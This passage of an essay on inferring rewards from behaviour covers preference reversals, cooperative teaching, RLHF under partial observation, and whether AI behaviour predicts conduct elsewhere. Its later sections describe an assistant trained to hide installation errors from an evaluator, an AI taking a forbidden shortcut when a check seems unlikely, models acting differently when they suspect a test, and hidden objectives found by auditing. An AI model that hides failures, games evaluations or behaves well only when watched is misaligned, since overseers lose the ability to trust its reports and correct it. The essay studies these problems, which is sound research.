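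This is evidence that human mistakes needn't resemble the adversarial ones in the proofs, but it covers a narrow case. The reward had one unknown number, so shaping couldn't make one candidate look like another. The assumed planner also improved in an unusually convenient way, by becoming more and more like the imitation program. A researcher improving a model of a person has no such program to mix in, and may get the predictions nearly right while still being wrong about the person's discount rate or beliefs.

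### A measurement that would settle it

A better test would use people whose rewards the experimenter knows, a reward with enough unknown numbers for shaping to matter, and planners that are wrong in realistic ways. People could play the small world for money, with a fixed chance that the game ends after each move. If that chance is one half, delaying a payment by one move halves its average value, which is the same as a discount rate of 0.5. Some players would receive the payments in R and others those in R′.

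Each player should play at two different ending probabilities. With only one, the ordinary ambiguity would cause losses even for an observer with the correct model of the planner, and nobody could distinguish those losses from the ones caused by a wrong model. Several observers would infer the payments, each using a different model of how the players plan, and the experimenter would grade the models by how well they predict new moves. Finally, the experimenter would use each inferred reward to plan for a third ending probability that no observer had seen.

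The number to record is the share of the available money that this plan loses. If that share falls steadily towards zero as the models predict better, the first three views can work with imperfect planners. If it stays high even for models that predict nearly every move, they can't, and research should focus on how people actually plan.

The experimenter would have to provide the players' payments. Chan, Critch and Dragan chose simulation partly because nobody has independent access to the rewards people bring with them.

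## Second point of dispute: whether a true reward exists and who can point to it

Rabin's receiver can assume that the sender chose the message 20 before anyone computed the ciphertext 15, still knows the message, and can identify it by truthfully reporting two bits, its parity and Jacobi symbol. Someone inferring a reward can't make similar assumptions, because the person they are watching may have no settled reward, or may have one but be unable to convey it.

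### Preferences made by the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets like this one. The first bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The second gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the first bet over the second, but put a higher price on the second when asked what each is worth to them.

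If both answers correctly report what the person wants, no reward fits them, because the choice implies that the first bet is worth more than the other and the prices imply that it is worth less. The set of candidate rewards is empty, as the set of candidate inputs was for the receiver who got the value 2, which isn't a square modulo 77.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concluded that people often form a preference while answering, and that how they are asked affects the preference they form. People who choose between bets seem to go mainly by the odds, while people who name a price start from the dollar amounts. Tversky and Thaler (1990) illustrated the dispute with three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Reward inference can work under either of the first two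 views, since both assume that a pitch is a ball or a strike before the umpire calls it.

Constructed preferences can still look orderly. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec played people an unpleasant sound, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear sounds of various lengths. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, and the 50-cent group wanted more throughout. An observer could learn from either group that people find longer sounds worse, but the overall level of the prices came partly from a number the experimenters had picked.

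Under the first view, behaviour also did not determine a level, but that level was a hidden fact about the agent. Here the level may not have existed until the experimenters asked.

### The case for stable aims

The economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the reversals in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, but found the same pattern when they paid people according to their answers. Later evidence was more favorable to stable preferences. Chu and Chu (1990) traded with people whose answers conflicted, selling them the bet they had priced higher, swapping it for the bet they preferred, and buying that one back for less. After losing money this way a few times, people mostly stopped contradicting themselves.

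In 1996 Plott proposed that people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. This seems plausible for decisions that people make often and whose results they see quickly, but less so for choosing a career, which few people get much practice at.

We can't settle this dispute from behaviour alone. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, for any reward and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward, so a believer in stable preferences can always explain a reversal as a mistake. A sceptic can reply that nothing in the behaviour shows which of the two answers was the mistake.

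A more modest way to defend the idea of a true reward is to do so without claiming that the reward is stored anywhere in the person. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, take this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description is useful because it helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes. In the same way, a reward can be true if it predicts behaviour well. The economists who studied Danish car buyers needed only a reward of this kind.

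On this account, there is a fact about whether someone has R or R′ as long as there is a fact about what they would do at another discount rate. There is no fact about whether to add 1 to every reward, because nothing the person would do depends on it. But a useful description of someone's behaviour may not be a reliable guide to what would be good for them. Similarly, attributing a "belief" to the bear can be excellent for predicting what it does, even if the bear is not a source of information about the climate.

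### Preferences as the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences even where people have them. One of its objections is that a reward puts everything on a single scale, while some values may not be comparable. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music. If they valued the two equally, a small rise in a lawyer's salary would make them prefer law. Often they still can't rank the two, and no single reward number for each career reproduces that pattern.

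They also object that rational choice theory has no criterion for which preferences are acceptable, so a system that perfectly satisfied a cruel preference would count as a success. They propose instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

Someone who works on reward inference could reply that a set of rewards can represent values that can't be ranked against each other, if one option counts as better only when every reward in the set scores it higher. They could add that role standards don't remove the need to find out what a particular person wants. A taxi driver who follows all the rules of the trade still has to know whether the passenger is going to the airport or the station. Both replies seem right to me for questions like the taxi ride, where the passenger's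 aim is settled before the trip begins, but they are weaker when the assistant's own questions help to form the aim.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should do for a person whose preferences change and whom the system can influence. Each either encourages the system to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be very useful.

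### A person who acts to be understood

Now suppose the person does have a reward and knows it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot act in the same environment and both try to maximize the person's reward, which only the person knows. The person therefore gains when the robot learns this reward, and may do better by giving up a little reward now to show the robot what they want.

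In an example from the 2016 paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip and a staple are together worth 100 cents to the person, and the robot has no idea how that value is split between them. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 48 cents and a staple 52. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth $1.04. The robot would infer that staples are worth more, but not how much more. If it had started out treating every split of a dollar between the two items as equally likely, its best estimate for a staple would now be 75 cents, and it would make 90 staples. If the person made one of each instead, they would give up 4 cents, but the robot would learn that the two are worth about the same.

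| Person makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.04 | 90 staples | $46.80 | $47.84 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |

The informative demonstration is better when 92 staples and 92 paperclips are each worth less than $51. The person should therefore make one of each if a paperclip is worth between about 45 and 55 cents.

The methods from the earlier views would assume the person was trying to earn as much as possible on that move. That assumption happens to do no harm here. Someone who considered only immediate value would make one of each only if the two were worth exactly the same, so the robot would still make 50 of each.

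Real people do adapt their behaviour in this way. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some participants to perform a task and others to teach it by demonstration. The teachers systematically changed what they did, and even standard IRL methods learned more from their demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell reports in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that solutions in which the person teaches can be substantially more efficient than methods based on imitation.

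### When the robot misreads the code

The two bits in Rabin's scheme work because the sender and receiver have agreed on what they mean. A receiver who read the parity bit backwards would pick 57 instead of 20. Demonstrations carry the same risk if the person and the robot interpret them differently.

Hadfield-Menell studies an extreme case, in which the person doesn't know their own best option at the start. A robot chooses among several slot machines, and the person learns from the payouts which machine is best. The person has buttons for telling the robot which machine to play, but can use them purely as signals. For instance, they might press the first button after a win and the second after a loss. Such a code can lead to the best possible learning, but if the robot decodes the signals differently, there is no limit to how badly the pair can do.

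So it matters which reading is safer when the robot can't tell whether a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that in games where both sides want the same thing, a literal reading is more robust to a mistake about whether the person is teaching. Their experiments with human data supported this. A designer can therefore welcome informative demonstrations without building a robot that depends on them. That seems a sensible default until the person and the robot have had a chance to agree on a code.

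Cooperation also assumes that the person wants the robot to know their reward. A buyer bargaining over a price has good reason to hide how much they would pay.

### An evaluator who sees only the log

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare records of the system's behaviour, and developers fit a reward to these comparisons and train the system to score well on it. When we discussed comparisons under the third view, we assumed that the judge saw everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the judge sees only part of the system's behaviour.

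In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide error messages during the CUDA installation, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. Suppose the evaluator would count a hidden failure as 5 worse than a visible one.

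If only the drivers appear in the log, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −9. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely would value such a log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. An open failure appears in the log and scores −4. The table gives the average results when the installation succeeds half the time.

| Plan | Real worth | Worth in the evaluator's eyes |
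|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 1 | 5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 |

Standard RLHF would therefore train the assistant to hide errors, even though the evaluator judges each log honestly and reasonably given what they believe. Lang and colleagues show that hiding scores higher whenever p, the evaluator's suspicion, is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. The threshold here is 50%. Their simulations switched between the two behaviours exactly where the formula predicted.

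More suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 20% of the time, so the best plan is to stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 60% sure that a short log hides a failure will rate that plan at −5. The assistant then learns to attempt the installation openly, which is worth −1 on average, to avoid the appearance of hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, an assistant that learns a plan that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these behaviors.

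### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

A designer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them. In the example, the designer would know that the rating of −1 was an average over two stories, and could look for rewards that explain all the ratings on that basis.

This can still leave several candidate rewards. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were left on or switched off. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, a value of 10 for each gives the same ratings as 0 for success with messages on and 20 for success with messages off. The second reward would make switching them off the best plan. The same averaging allowed a failed journey to be worth 56 under the second view, but here the weights are the evaluator's beliefs instead of the odds of arriving.

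Lang and colleagues describe the ambiguity exactly. Enough comparisons from a noisily rational evaluator determine the total score of every possible run, up to a constant and certain other changes. These are the changes in scores that some change in the reward could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation. Unlike potential shaping, they can alter which plan is best even in the same environment.

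In four test cases with simulated evaluators, the corrected method found the best plan in three and the standard method in none. One of the three successes was luck, because the feedback in that case also fitted other rewards.

If no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred scores. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results on discount rates, although the guarantee weakens if the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish some of the rewards.

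But nobody forms exact probabilities over thousands of lines of log. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that evaluators think in features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. The evaluator's rating is a weighted sum of the features they believe are present, and the designer wants to know the weights.

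Suppose an evaluator reviews several programs and misses a security flaw in one of them, the only flaw in the set. The ratings then give no information about how bad the evaluator considers flaws, so a reward that favours flaws fits as well as any other. Now the designer adds a program with an obvious flaw. If the evaluator gives it −8 and gives 2 to a program that seems to differ only in having no flaw, a flaw must lower the reward by 10. The designer can then subtract 10 from the rating of the program whose flaw the evaluator missed. An evaluator can therefore make mistakes about particular programs and still reveal what they want, provided the designer knows what they believed.

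More generally, the ambiguity vanishes if the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw in the examples. Prior knowledge about how much the evaluator values each feature can reduce the number of examples needed. In another of Lang and Forré's illustrations, four stories are enough to work out how much a child likes rule-breaking, scariness, moral lessons and stories told out of order. Three are enough if children are known to like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

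It is difficult to know the evaluator's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that the designer can use a richer model instead, if it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but don't test this. They also point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" fits any evaluator perfectly but is useless, because specifying it requires already knowing the answer. Here too, the designer needs something like the normative assumptions of the fourth view.

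### Predicting an AI from what it has done

When the observed agent is an AI, the observer can often run it as many times as they like. Bellot and colleagues ask how much these runs would reveal under generous assumptions. They assume that the AI knows the true effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed, that it always takes the decision it expects to score best, and that the observer knows its goal. Only the AI's model of how the world works is hidden, and that model determines what it expects to happen in other environments.

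Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the training data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 for half of them. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes another drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

The original 40% give treatment 1 an advantage of 20 percentage points, measured over the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure is healthy, so the AI might expect treatment 1 to help all of them and treatment 2 none, or the reverse. Its estimate of treatment 1's overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = 80 points, and the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

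If 80% of the training patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates, the advantage would have been between 20 and 60 points, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. Behaviour is most informative about new conditions that resemble those common in training. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI did before.

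The AI's aim may also be uncertain. Training might have led the medical AI to pursue its own idea of health, which usually but not always agrees with the test result the designers care about. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases where the test result is good, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −40 to −64 points. With no assumption about how they are related, it falls to −100 points, so the observer has learned nothing.

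### Behaviour under suspicion of a test

All these limits assume that the observer knows what situation the AI thinks it is in. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often remark that they are in a test, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

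Suppose an AI gains 1 by taking a forbidden shortcut and loses 3 if someone is checking. It will take the shortcut only if it thinks the chance of a check is below one third. In tests where it puts that chance at 90%, it behaves exactly like an AI that dislikes shortcuts, so we can't infer which aim an AI has by running more tests of this kind. The two behave differently in ordinary use, where the first AI puts the chance at 10%.

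A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always change its behaviour. According to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped some concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

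*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 7% of the time instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

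Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. Its results improved if the description was correct and got worse if it was wrong. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

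If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, in either direction, an observer who fits a reward to its test behaviour may be fitting the model's prediction about the test.

### What would settle each question

Researchers could partly test whether people have stable rewards by asking the same people about the same trade-offs through choices, prices and demonstrations. They would infer a reward from two of the methods and use it to predict the answers given by the third, then repeat the test after people had gained experience and again some months later. If the predictions improved with practice, Plott would be right about those decisions. If the answers kept depending on the method, there would be no single reward to recover. Neither result would settle the main claim of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which is about what AI systems ought to serve.

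An experimenter could test how much a willing person can help by paying people according to a reward with many unknown parameters and having them teach it to a robot without agreeing on a code. The experimenter could then compare how much money is lost when the robot interprets what people do literally and when it interprets it as teaching, to see which interpretation suits untrained people.

For feedback, the natural way to test a belief model is to show evaluators the full record after they have rated the partial one. The model is good enough if it predicts how their ratings change. This test works only for tasks that someone can still check in full, and one would have to hope that the model also works for harder ones.

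Researchers can train an AI system to pursue an aim they have chosen, so they know its true aim in a way they can't with people. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. One failure is weak evidence about how much behaviour can reveal. Repeating the exercise with many known aims, and with models that do and don't suspect a test, would show how often behaviour alone is enough to identify the aim and how much less often it is enough when the model suspects a test.
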